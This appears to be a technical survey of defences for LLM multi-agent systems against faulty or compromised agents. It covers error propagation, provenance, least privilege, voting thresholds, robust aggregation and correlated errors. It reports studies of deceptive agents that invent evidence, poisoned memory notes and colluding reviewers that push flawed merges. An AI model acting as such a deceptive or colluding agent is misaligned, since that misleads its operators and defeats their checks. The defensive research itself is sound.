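Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty at a time in six systems, either by rewriting its role so that it introduced subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in groups of peers, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The ranking held for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The same technique can also be used to test a finished system.

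Putting an orchestrator on top of a split task does not necessarily make it safe. In the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, several agents worked on the same subtask and a judge or critic could compare their versions, whereas in the chains the faulty agent was the only one writing code. The advantage of the hierarchies may therefore come from replication. A builder can get the same benefit in a split task by having several instances do each risky step and vote on the result.

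Adding checks greatly helped the chains. In one three-agent chain, a faulty coder cut the share of programming problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent to challenge what it received, and adding an inspector to correct messages between agents, raised the share back to 75.0%. But the inspector has to read every message, and anyone who compromises it can alter any of them.

Faulty agents that hand out tasks did somewhat more harm than faulty agents that carry them out. In one system, success fell to 22.0% with a faulty product manager and to 26.8% with a faulty coder.

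Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, offer a mathematical model of how one false claim spreads. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. In each round, an agent drops the claim with probability δ, and each agent that relies on it passes it to any given reader with probability β. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β sⱼ(t))],

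where the product runs over all agents j whose output agent i reads. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes the claim on.

While few agents rely on the claim, its reach grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round, so it spreads if

βρ > δ.

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections feed back into each other. It is √9 = 3 for nine workers who exchange messages only with an orchestrator, and 8 for nine peers who all read each other. If β is 0.1, each agent must have more than a 30% chance of dropping the claim each round to keep it from spreading among the orchestrated workers, and more than an 80% chance to keep it from spreading among the peers.

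The condition is less useful for choosing a layout than it seems. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real runs, they estimated δ at between 0 and 0.025, meaning that agents rarely dropped a false claim they had adopted. Almost any layout with feedback is therefore over the threshold. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero and the condition gives no warning, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

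Their comparison of where a false claim starts is more useful in practice. In two systems with a central agent, or orchestrator, a claim planted in the orchestrator reached every agent. When planted in a worker, it reached 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other. The researchers put the claim in the agents' standing instructions, which agents are built to follow, so an error picked up from a document may well spread less. A worker's error tends to stay local as long as the orchestrator doesn't adopt it, but Wang and Mannby's orchestrators often adopted such errors because they had no other evidence.

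### Who reads the evidence

The strongest model should read whatever the decision depends on. If a builder can afford a strong model in only one role, it may be better to use it for the workers than for the orchestrator, where it is commonly used. On a web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For OpenAI's and Google's models, using the strong model in both roles was better still.

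This gives up much of the saving that makes delegation attractive. Wang and Mannby note that a cheaper worker often costs about a tenth as much per token (the word fragments providers charge for), and reading is the part of the job that uses many tokens. The payment company can keep some of the saving by letting cheap workers find material without judging it. For example, a cheap worker can list the places where the code rounds an amount, and the reviewer then reads them. The worker may miss a place, so ordinary code is better for anything a text search can find.

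A strong reader doesn't help if the orchestrator invents things. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in systems that write research reports. In one system, TrajectoryKit, every confirmed error in the final report came from the orchestrator, which had made something up in 95% of these cases. Builders should find out where their own system's errors arise before they pay for stronger workers.

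### What a report must carry

A worker may judge its evidence correctly and still mislead the orchestrator by summarizing it in prose. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses 100 sets of web pages that seem to confirm a claim independently but all go back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Asked directly, GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 cases correctly. When the next model received only GPT-4o's written summary, it called the claim established in 76 cases. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict as a label reduced that to 3 cases.

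The label has to state the verdict. When Jiao and colleagues gave the model that did worst on the test a map of which page cited which, it still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established, but with the verdict it presented none that way. The verdict worked as well in a fixed data field as in a standard sentence. This assumes the verdict is right, and a wrong one would presumably pass to later instances just as easily.

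*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar benefit in chains of five stages. Keeping each claim's support status, source, evidence and history separate from its wording reduced unsupported additions, compared with passing on text alone. For the payment company, a worker's report on a rounding rule could have these fields:

- the claim, in one sentence
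- the file and line where the evidence stands, and its exact words
- the author and date of that record
- any record that disagrees
- whatever the worker tried to open and couldn't
- a verdict: the record settles the claim, only repeats it, or doesn't support it

The orchestrator should attach the original question verbatim so that a worker can notice if the task has changed. Ordinary code can check that each quotation appears where the worker says it does, and can fill in the author and date from the version history. The check catches invented quotations, but not an accurate quotation from a forged record, or a compromised worker that leaves the field for disagreeing records empty.

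Xie and colleagues measured the overhead of a more thorough version. Their software breaks every message into individual claims and compares each with the claims already confirmed. It sends contradicted claims back to the agent that wrote them, and the builder chooses how to handle uncertain claims. The table compares three policies for uncertain claims with having agents only reread their own messages.

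| Method | Runs whose result stayed free of the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reread their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Uncertain claims pass with a warning | 89% | 21,200 | 150 s |
| Software checks uncertain claims from central agents | 93% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Software checks all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,600 | 218 s |

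Of the three policies, the one that uses the fewest tokens provides most of the benefit. Checking every uncertain claim nearly doubles token use and adds one more percentage point. But the labels help little without blocking. When the researchers kept the checks and switched off the blocking, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no defence.

Builders have little outside evidence on whether a given product preserves provenance from start to finish. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain. It also found that the systems' descriptions do not establish that anyone would notice altered records. The software that passes the messages should therefore keep the record where the workers cannot reach it.

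### What each instance may do

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. It limits what a weak or compromised worker can do beyond sending a bad report. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* describes a run in which a user asked to have an add-on installed. The orchestrator called a worker that inspected the archive, copied its contents into a permanent folder and reported success. The orchestrator requested no independent check before or after. If the worker had had read-only access, it could have assessed the add-on, but something else would have had to act on that assessment to install it.

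In the payment review, the workers can read files but can't change them, and neither they nor the orchestrator can merge. A short program merges the change after counting the votes. The practical drawbacks are that someone has to maintain the permissions, and that the company needs a sealed-off copy of the system where reviewers can run code to test their suspicions.

Applying the principle too eagerly recreates the problem that Wang and Mannby found. An orchestrator that only hands out work doesn't strictly need access to the files, but the orchestrators in their failing systems lacked that access. It is safer to grant read access broadly while restricting write access. Broader read access does expose the orchestrator to more planted text, which is another reason not to give it the power to merge.

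Builders should also find out whether the product enforces a restriction. In Claude Code, Wang and Mannby could remove the orchestrator's file tools with a setting. Codex had no such setting for delegation, so they had to tell the orchestrator to delegate and then check whether it had done so in each run.

### One look at the source before acting

The most direct remedy is to open the original record just before a decision. Wang and Mannby tried several versions of this in a trial where the undefended system failed in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the worker to quote the original record reduced the failures to 3, and merely warning that the store might be unreliable reduced them to 1. The runs in which the orchestrator was told to read the record itself had no failures. With 40 runs each, the difference between the warning and the quotation may be due to chance.

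The warning is worth including because it takes almost no effort, but it gives an auditor nothing to examine afterwards, as a quotation or an opened file would. Checking sources uses some of the time and context that delegation was meant to save. The payment company limits this by checking only the claims that would change a vote. If a reviewer would approve the change only because of a note saying that the rounding rule has changed, the reviewer has to open both the note and the rule first.

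The check should come early if other work builds on the claim. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step came after nearly four. A claim may therefore need checking both when it first enters the shared work and again before the merge, which doubles the work of checking.

Checking the source doesn't help if the attacker can write a flawless forgery into it. Once the forgeries had no giveaways, both products failed almost every time, even when the orchestrator read them itself. The payment company therefore accepts rules that decide whether money moves only from records that a single programmer's account can't change, such as a policy file whose changes two people must approve. This slows every legitimate change to the policy.

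## Choosing the rule that combines the answers

After the reviewers read the change, a rule combines their nine answers into one verdict. That rule determines how many compromised answers it takes to make the verdict wrong, and how often honest mistakes make it wrong without any attacker.

The comparison below assumes that nobody has tampered with the aggregator, which is ordinary code, and that honest instances err independently. The second assumption is optimistic. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), combining three models raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with the gain of about 9 points expected if their errors were independent.

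| Rule | What it returns | Compromised inputs tolerated among *n* | Among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | The option that more than half chose | Fewer than half | 4 |
| Supermajority | "Merge" if at least *q* approve, otherwise "reject" | *q* − 1 can't force a merge; *n* − *q* can't block one | For *q* = 6: 5 and 3 |
| Veto | "Merge" only if all approve | *n* − 1 can't force a merge; one can block it | 8 and 0 |
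| Median | The middle value | Fewer than half | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | The average after dropping the *b* highest and *b* lowest values | *b* | For *b* = 2: 2 |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all inputs | Fewer than half | 4 |
| Synthesis by a model | A text written after reading all the answers | No guaranteed number | 0 |

For the three voting rules, "tolerated" means the verdict is right as long as every honest reviewer is right. For the median and the trimmed mean, it means the result stays within the range of the honest values. For the geometric median, it means the result stays near the honest values.

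### Majority, supermajority and veto

Honest reviewers also make mistakes, so in practice each rule tolerates fewer compromised reviewers than the table shows. The table lists a majority vote as tolerating four, but when honest mistakes are included, the vote is wrong 41% of the time with four compromised reviewers and 2.6% of the time with two.

Raising the number of approvals needed, *q*, makes it harder to force a bad merge but easier to block a good one. The numbers of compromised reviewers the panel can withstand in each direction always add up to *n* − 1, which is eight for this panel. To withstand *f* compromised reviewers in both directions, a panel needs a *q* between *f* + 1 and *n* − *f*, so for two compromised reviewers any *q* from three to seven works in principle. The next table adds errors by honest reviewers and assumes that compromised reviewers approve every flawed change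 and reject every sound one.

| Approvals needed | Flawed change merges, none compromised | Flawed change merges, two compromised | Sound change rejected, none compromised | Sound change rejected, two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09% | 2.6% | 0.09% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.27% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 0.02% | 5.3% | 52% |
| 8 | under 0.00001% | 0.0006% | 23% | 100% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 61% | 100% |

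Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false merges, even with two compromised reviewers. But honest errors alone reject 61% of good changes, and a single compromised reviewer can block every change. Builders can adopt this rule without noticing. For example, a script that blocks a merge whenever Anthropic's Code Review rates any finding as important gives every reviewing agent a veto, limited only by the service's check of findings before it posts them. If such a gate blocks too many sound changes, programmers will probably learn to override it, even when it blocks flawed ones.

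The threshold should be a fixed number of approvals, not a share of the answers received. If an attacker controls two of nine reviewers and can make six of the honest ones crash, a rule that requires "a majority of those that answered" lets the two compromised reviewers outvote the one honest reviewer left and merge a malicious change. Requiring at least five approvals would block the change, because only three reviewers can still answer.

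### Setting the threshold by what errors cost

Majority voting treats both kinds of error alike, which rarely suits the task. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, weigh them with this formula:

loss = P(reject a sound change) + κ × P(merge a flawed one).

Here κ is the ratio of flawed to sound changes, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false merge to the harm from a false rejection. As κ rises, the best threshold rises or stays the same.

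Suppose the payment company sees fifty sound changes for every flawed one, and a false merge costs a thousand times as much as a false rejection. Then κ is 1000 ÷ 50 = 20. If no reviewers are compromised, the loss is 0.019 for five approvals, 0.010 for six and 0.053 for seven, so six is best. Now suppose an attacker who wants to steal money rather than obstruct work compromises two reviewers, who then approve everything. The loss becomes 0.51 for five approvals, 0.057 for six and 0.029 for seven, so the best threshold is now seven.

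Li and Hai tested this approach on 174,384 votes from 28 models, cast on four kinds of yes-or-no judgment. One was code review of 357 programs, 157 of which contained a planted change that made them fail a test. They set the thresholds using half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. On their scale, the loss was 60.3 for majority voting and 52.5 for thresholds based on how serious each kind of mistake is, with errors treated as independent. Modelling how the errors coincide lowered it only slightly more, to 50.8. A builder who has no data on shared errors can therefore get most of the benefit by deciding how serious each kind of mistake is.

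Because the company fears theft more than delay, it has good reason to require seven approvals. An attacker with two compromised reviewers and three submissions then succeeds about 0.05% of the time, compared with 7.5% under a simple majority. However, the panel also wrongly rejects one in nineteen sound changes. If the two compromised reviewers obstruct, it rejects about half of all sound changes, but obstruction on that scale is hard to miss.

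### How large a lead is safe

The count itself shows whether *f* compromised votes could have decided a particular verdict. Suppose the leading option is ahead of the runner-up by *m* votes. Moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up takes one vote from the first and gives one to the second, so the lead shrinks by two. No alteration of a single vote can shrink it by more. Altering *f* votes therefore shifts the lead by at most 2*f*, and

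if *m* > 2*f*, no choice of *f* altered votes changes the winner.

Altering one vote can shift the lead by two, so two altered votes can overturn a lead of three (six to three) but not a lead of five (seven to two). With nine reviewers and *f* = 2, requiring a safe lead before every merge therefore means requiring seven approvals. An attacker who adds or suppresses votes, without altering any, can shift the lead by only one per vote.

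The guarantee is that the verdict matches the one an unaltered panel would have given, which may still be wrong. The guarantee also depends on a limit to how many votes one attack can alter, and a poisoned description that all nine reviewers read can alter all nine votes.

Certified methods supply that cap by controlling what each voter reads. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, considers an assistant that answers questions about company policy from notes saved in earlier sessions, to which a legitimate user has added a false one. The system retrieves 20 notes, draws five at random, has the model answer from those, and repeats this five times. Each draw misses the false note with probability 15/20, so each answer has a 25% chance of being tainted. The chance that at least three of the five are tainted is

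10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%,

and this bounds the attacker's success even if the model believes the false note every time it sees it. In 450 trials the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, against 93% or more with no defence. The bound weakens fast, to 40% for two false notes and 68% for three. A rival method that compares the model's answers with and without the notes did better in the same test, at 3.8%, but it comes with no bound. Sharma's proof also concerns strict majorities, while the algorithm returns the most common of three labels, so a split among the clean answers could in principle let two tainted ones through.

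Sharma also found that a minority can win the vote because of how a program compares answers. If it counts identical strings, three honest answers that are worded differently get one vote each, and two identical false ones win. On the same 15 sets of answers, the attack succeeded 14 times when votes were counted by string and twice when they were counted by meaning. Sharma used a model to label each answer as correct, malicious or neither. A judge that could do this reliably in a real deployment would make the vote mostly unnecessary, so it is more practical to have every voter pick from a fixed list. The payment reviewers return "merge" or "reject" in a data field, and the program ignores everything else they write.

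*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for small changes to the input. If more than half of the models agree on a verdict and each of them keeps it under every such change, the majority vote keeps it too. In *Enhancing robustness of LLM-driven multi-agent systems through randomized smoothing*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) repeat a group's decision under random variation, derive a probabilistic guarantee from the results, and test it in simulations.

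### Medians and averages for numbers and vectors

Some panels return a number. Suppose the company asks its nine reviewers how many dollars a day a rounding change could cost. Seven honest reviewers answer 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105 and 110, which have a mean and median of 100. Two compromised reviewers answer 1,000,000. The mean of all nine answers is 222,300, and a single compromised reviewer could have moved it to any value. The median is 102. A trimmed mean, which drops the two highest and two lowest answers and averages the remaining five, is 103.

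The median of nine answers stays within the range of the honest answers even if four are false. If all four are huge, the median is the largest honest answer. With only two false values, whatever they are, the median stays in the middle of the honest group, between 98 and 102 here, and the trimmed mean stays between 97 and 103. The trimmed mean uses five answers where the median uses one, so ordinary noise usually affects it less. But if a third reviewer also answered 1,000,000, one false value would survive the trimming and push the result above 200,000, so the builder has to set *b* at least as high as *f*.

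Under either rule, an attacker can still choose where the result falls within the range of honest answers. If the company sends every change with an estimated cost of 100 or more to a human, two compromised reviewers who answer zero can lower the median to 98, and the change won't go to a human. The company should be as suspicious of an estimate that close to a limit as it would be of a five-to-four vote.

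For vectors, which are lists of numbers, there is no single middle value. The *geometric median* is the point *y* that minimizes the total distance to the inputs,

Σ ‖xᵢ − y‖.

Every input pulls on this point with the same strength however far away it lies, so a compromised input gains nothing in strength by being extreme. If all the honest inputs lie within a distance *r* of some centre, the triangle inequality shows that the geometric median lies within

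2(n − f) r ÷ (n − 2f)

of that centre. For nine inputs this is 2.8*r* with two compromised and 10*r* with four. With five compromised there is no bound.

Models' judgments often have several parts, so combining them can mean combining vectors. In DecentLLMs, several evaluator models score each candidate answer on several qualities, and the system takes the geometric median of their scores. This limits a dishonest evaluator's influence, but it does not protect against a dishonest answer that honest evaluators like. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also criticizes the filtering as brittle when the evaluators' scores vary widely.

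### Voting on every step of a long task

The number of votes does not have to be fixed in advance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule called *first-to-ahead-by-k*, which samples answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. Voting stops after *k* votes if the first *k* answers all agree, and otherwise continues until one answer has that lead.

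Suppose there are two possible answers and each vote is right with probability *p*. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and form its mirror image by turning each right vote into a wrong one and the reverse. The original contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, the right answer wins with probability

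P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and an answer wins once it leads by *k* votes. The odds that the winning answer is right are then 9ᵏ to one at *p* = 0.9 and 99ᵏ to one at *p* = 0.99. A 90% chance of completing a million steps without error requires odds of about 9.5 million to one at each step. At *p* = 0.9, a lead of seven votes gives only 4.8 million to one and a lead of eight gives 43 million, so *k* must be 8. At *p* = 0.99, a lead of three gives 970,000 to one and a lead of four gives 96 million, so *k* must be 4. The average number of votes per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), which is ten in the first case and just over four in the second.

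The required *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger *k* to stay reliable. This holds only if the system votes on each small step. When one call produces many steps, two calls seldom agree on all of them, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, was small even for 2025 and got 0.22% of steps wrong in a trial run. With *k* = 3, the system made every move correctly.

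The projected cost was about $3,500. Meyerson and colleagues also projected the cost of using other models, and a low price per token did not ensure a low total cost. GPT-4.1 nano costs a quarter as much per token but got 36% of steps wrong, so it would have needed *k* = 29 and cost about $41,900. The open model gpt-oss-20B got 3.6% wrong and would have needed *k* = 6, at a cost of about $1,700. They did not use it because its hosting service was less reliable.

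The system also discarded every answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. In earlier trials, these had been signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. In the full run, repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them would have led to more steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Even with these answers discarded, one step took 18 votes to settle, which would almost never happen if errors were equally likely at every step.

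The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt contained the whole strategy, each step had one right answer, and a program could compare answers character by character. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that solving it doesn't require a language model. The result shows that voting can keep errors low over a very long task, but it doesn't show that a task like code review can be broken into steps of this kind.

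*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets the result as an example of a more general principle that splitting a task works when something cross-checks each piece. In the payment review, with one reader for each of the nine files, the review of a sound change went wrong 61% of the time. If the company instead takes votes on each file until one verdict is three ahead, it gets each file wrong once in 730 times and the whole review wrong 1.2% of the time. This takes about 34 file readings, compared with 81 when nine reviewers each read the whole change. Voting on each file would still miss the mismatch between cents and dollars, which no single file reveals.

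### When more votes make the result worse

The formula favours the right answer only if *p* is above one half. Suppose that 45% of the samples come from an attacker who always backs the same wrong answer, and that the honest 55% are right nine times in ten. Then

p = 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495.

With a required lead of *k* = 1, the right answer wins 49.5% of the time. That falls to 46% with *k* = 8, 27% with *k* = 50 and 12% with *k* = 100. Requiring a bigger lead here makes the attacker's answer more likely to win. With honest instances this accurate, that happens once the attacker supplies more than 44.4% of the samples, or four in nine.

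Below that point extra votes still help, but the attacker increases the number needed. If two samples in nine are false, *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.7. A million steps then require *k* = 19 and nearly 48 votes per step, up from ten.

The number of possible answers also matters. The payment verdict has only two, so every honest error adds a vote to the attacker's side. In a task with many possible wrong answers, honest errors are spread among them, which leaves the right answer with 49.5% of the votes against 45% for the attacker's. A larger *k* then helps again, although at *k* = 8 the right answer still wins only about 68% of the time.

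These figures apply when the attacker's share of the votes stays the same however many votes the system draws. That is true of a compromised provider that serves 45% of the calls, but not of a panel whose nine members each vote once, because two compromised members can never cast more than two votes. A builder who adopts first-to-ahead-by-*k* should therefore track where the votes come from. If disputed questions go to whichever instance answers fastest, an attacker with fast instances gets a larger share of the votes that settle them.

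### Aggregators that are themselves models

Many questions can't be answered from a fixed list, so systems often have a model read all the answers and write a synthesis. The arguments based on counting answers don't apply to this method, because one persuasive answer can outweigh several sound ones.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested this on a *Mixture-of-Agents*, in which models work in layers and each layer reads the previous layer's answers. Theirs had two layers of three agents and a final aggregator. The score was how often, across 805 general questions, a judge model preferred the system's answer to one by an early GPT-4, corrected for length. Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the aggregator of the mixture. When Wolf and colleagues instructed one of the six agents to argue for the opposite conclusion, and allowed it to invent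 evidence, the mixture's score fell to 37.9%, slightly below that of Llama alone.

That agent was the largest model in the system, Llama 3.1 405B. Smaller deceptive agents in the same position lowered the score by 4.5 to 7 points, less than the full gain. A larger aggregator wrote better answers but lost about as many points to deception.

Accuracy fell further, from 92.8% to 44.3%, in a reading test where each agent saw one part of a passage and the aggregator saw none of it. The aggregator read the work of one deceptive agent and two honest agents that had been given the right answer. If each agent had named its answer and a program had counted them, the deceptive agent would have lost two to one. In a version where every agent saw the whole passage and the aggregator was Llama 3.1 70B, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%, which again suggests that splitting the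 evidence makes each agent harder to contradict.

The defences that worked took the decision away from the aggregator. In the reading test, one of them converted the three texts into vectors, sorted them into two clusters by similarity, and dropped the smaller cluster before passing the rest to the aggregator. Accuracy recovered to 82%. When the aggregator instead received all three texts with a note of which cluster each belonged to, accuracy reached only 55%. Another defence ran the aggregator on different subsets of the texts and took a majority vote. It reached only 61%, because four of the seven non-empty subsets of three texts contain the deceptive one.

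These models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) built systems from GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and other models for 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. A manager hands each subtask to a group of ten agents and combines their answers. In one group, two of the ten agents were malicious. The attacker practised on an imitation of the system for up to 15 rounds, with one model writing false answers and another criticizing them.

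When the manager summarized the answers, an attacker who knew neither the honest answers, nor the rule, nor the manager's model spoiled 61% of the news tasks and got a chosen false answer accepted in 49%. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time in the worst case. Screening the answers for hidden instructions before summarizing them did not make the system safe, and neither did choosing the answer with the highest confidence score. Wang and colleagues did not test a plain vote over fixed options, in which the attacker's two agents would have had two of the ten votes.

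The proposed rule, SecMAS, selects one answer instead of summarizing them all. It converts each answer into a vector and measures its similarity to every other answer. With *n* answers and at most *f* malicious ones, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, and SecMAS selects the answer with the highest score. If two of ten answers are colluding, they can be identical, but each is scored against six neighbours, at least five of which are honest. SecMAS reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero in all five fields, even when the attacker knew the rule and had optimized against it.

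Wang and colleagues prove that the selected answer can't be far from the right one if the honest answers are close to it. For *n* = 10 answers with *f* = 2 malicious ones, if every honest answer has a similarity of at least 0.98 to the right one, where 1 means the same direction, then the selected answer has a similarity of at least 0.80. The proof requires *n* > 2*f* + 1, so nine answers can include at most three malicious ones.

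Whether 0.80 is close enough depends on the task. The false answers in the experiments were very different from the correct ones, but in a payment review, "the limit is $500" and "the limit is $5,000" are nearly the same text, and a rule that compares texts by general similarity could easily choose the wrong one. SecMAS is a reasonable choice for reports and recommendations. If the decision depends on one figure or word, a program should extract it from each answer and take a vote or a median.

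A model can also be trained to count opinions before it combines them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes such training for a model that drafts consensus statements from people's opinions, some of which contain planted instructions. The training rewards the model for listing each participant's stance and working out the majority before drafting. An auditor can compare this list with the inputs, but the model still writes the list, so an attacker can try to corrupt it.

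The payment company doesn't need to take that risk. Its program first counts the nine votes and sets the verdict. A model then reads the reviewers' comments and writes an explanation for the programmer, but nothing it writes can change the verdict.

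## Measuring how independent the instances are

The low error rates expected from voting in the payment review depend on the reviewers making errors independently. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proves that if they do, and each is right more than half the time, adding enough voters brings the majority vote as close to certainty as the builder likes. Errors are *correlated* when several instances get the same cases wrong more often than they would by chance, which limits how much extra voters can improve accuracy. A builder can measure this correlation before relying on a vote.

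### From correlation to effective votes

Suppose two reviewers judge the same test changes, with error rates p₁ and p₂. The correlation between their errors is

φ = [P(both wrong) − p₁p₂] ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The phi coefficient (φ) between two instances' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err together. Two payment reviewers that each err on 10% of changes would both be wrong on 1% of them by chance. If both are wrong on 4.5%, then φ = (0.045 − 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.39.

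For a larger panel, φ is the average over all pairs, of which nine reviewers have 36. The *effective number of votes* is how many independent votes would carry the same information as the correlated votes actually cast. The formula comes from comparing how much the share of wrong votes varies from case to case. With *k* independent voters, the variance of that share is the variance of one vote divided by *k*. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*k* − 1)φ, so the panel is as noisy as an independent panel of size

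effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 independent votes, and ninety are equivalent to 2.51. As the number of judges *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, here 2.56, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above that limit.

A minimum error rate remains too. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model each answer as depending partly on a factor that all the models share and partly on noise of its own. With endless voters the noise averages out, but the shared factor stays. If each model errs with probability ε, the best possible combination of their answers still errs with probability

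Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) ÷ √ρ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores behind the answers (a different quantity from φ). For ε = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 3.5%.

### Nine judges with two votes' worth of information

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two datasets, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third dataset, they chose the better of two explanations. Each dataset had 1,000 items, and the answer that most of 100 people had chosen for an item counted as correct.

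To predict how independent judges would score, Kohli estimated how often each model made each kind of mistake at three levels of difficulty, then simulated panels whose members erred independently at those rates. The last row of the table shows results from a further test, in which the models picked the better of two replies to a user.

| Task | φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Prediction for independent judges |
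|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choice of explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choice of reply | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three main datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. On the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

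Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight and estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

Disagreement among the people explains only a little of this result. They disagreed about many of the items, so the models may have been "wrong" together because they settled on a defensible minority reading. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. A more serious limitation is that the study tested models from 2024 and 2025 on short language judgments. Kohli notes that correlation may differ in code review.

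If the payment reviewers turned out to be that correlated, the vote would help little. With a 10% error rate for each reviewer, φ = 0.391 and changes whose difficulty varies smoothly (a beta distribution), the majority of nine would be wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 0.09% if the reviewers were independent.

### Larger and newer measurements

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more models, though older ones. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched 33% of the time. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

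Better models may well have more correlated errors, but they also make fewer of them. Two reviewers that each err 10% of the time, and whose errors correlate at φ = 0.39, are both wrong on 4.5% of changes, compared with 1.2% for two that each err 2% of the time with φ = 0.6. A builder who picks models only for low φ could therefore end up with the worse panel.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded many correct answers.

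The conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and their average accuracy was only 0.746. Voting helps a builder who can't tell which model is best. A builder with enough labelled cases to identify the best model may get more correct answers by using it alone, but then a single compromised instance would control every decision.

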